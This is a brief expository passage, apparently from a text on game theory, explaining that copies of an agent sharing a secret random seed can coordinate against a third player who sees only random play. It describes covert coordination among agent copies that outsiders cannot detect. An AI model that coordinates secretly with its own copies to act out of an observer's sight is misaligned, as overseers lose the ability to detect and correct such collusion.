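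Similarity can also be an advantage. Copies of an agent that share a secret seed can coordinate their moves against a third player who sees only random play, much like the punishers who secretly agree on their machines before the game. The copies need a common source of randomness that outsiders cannot guess, so a shared habit of choosing whichever option comes first would not be enough.
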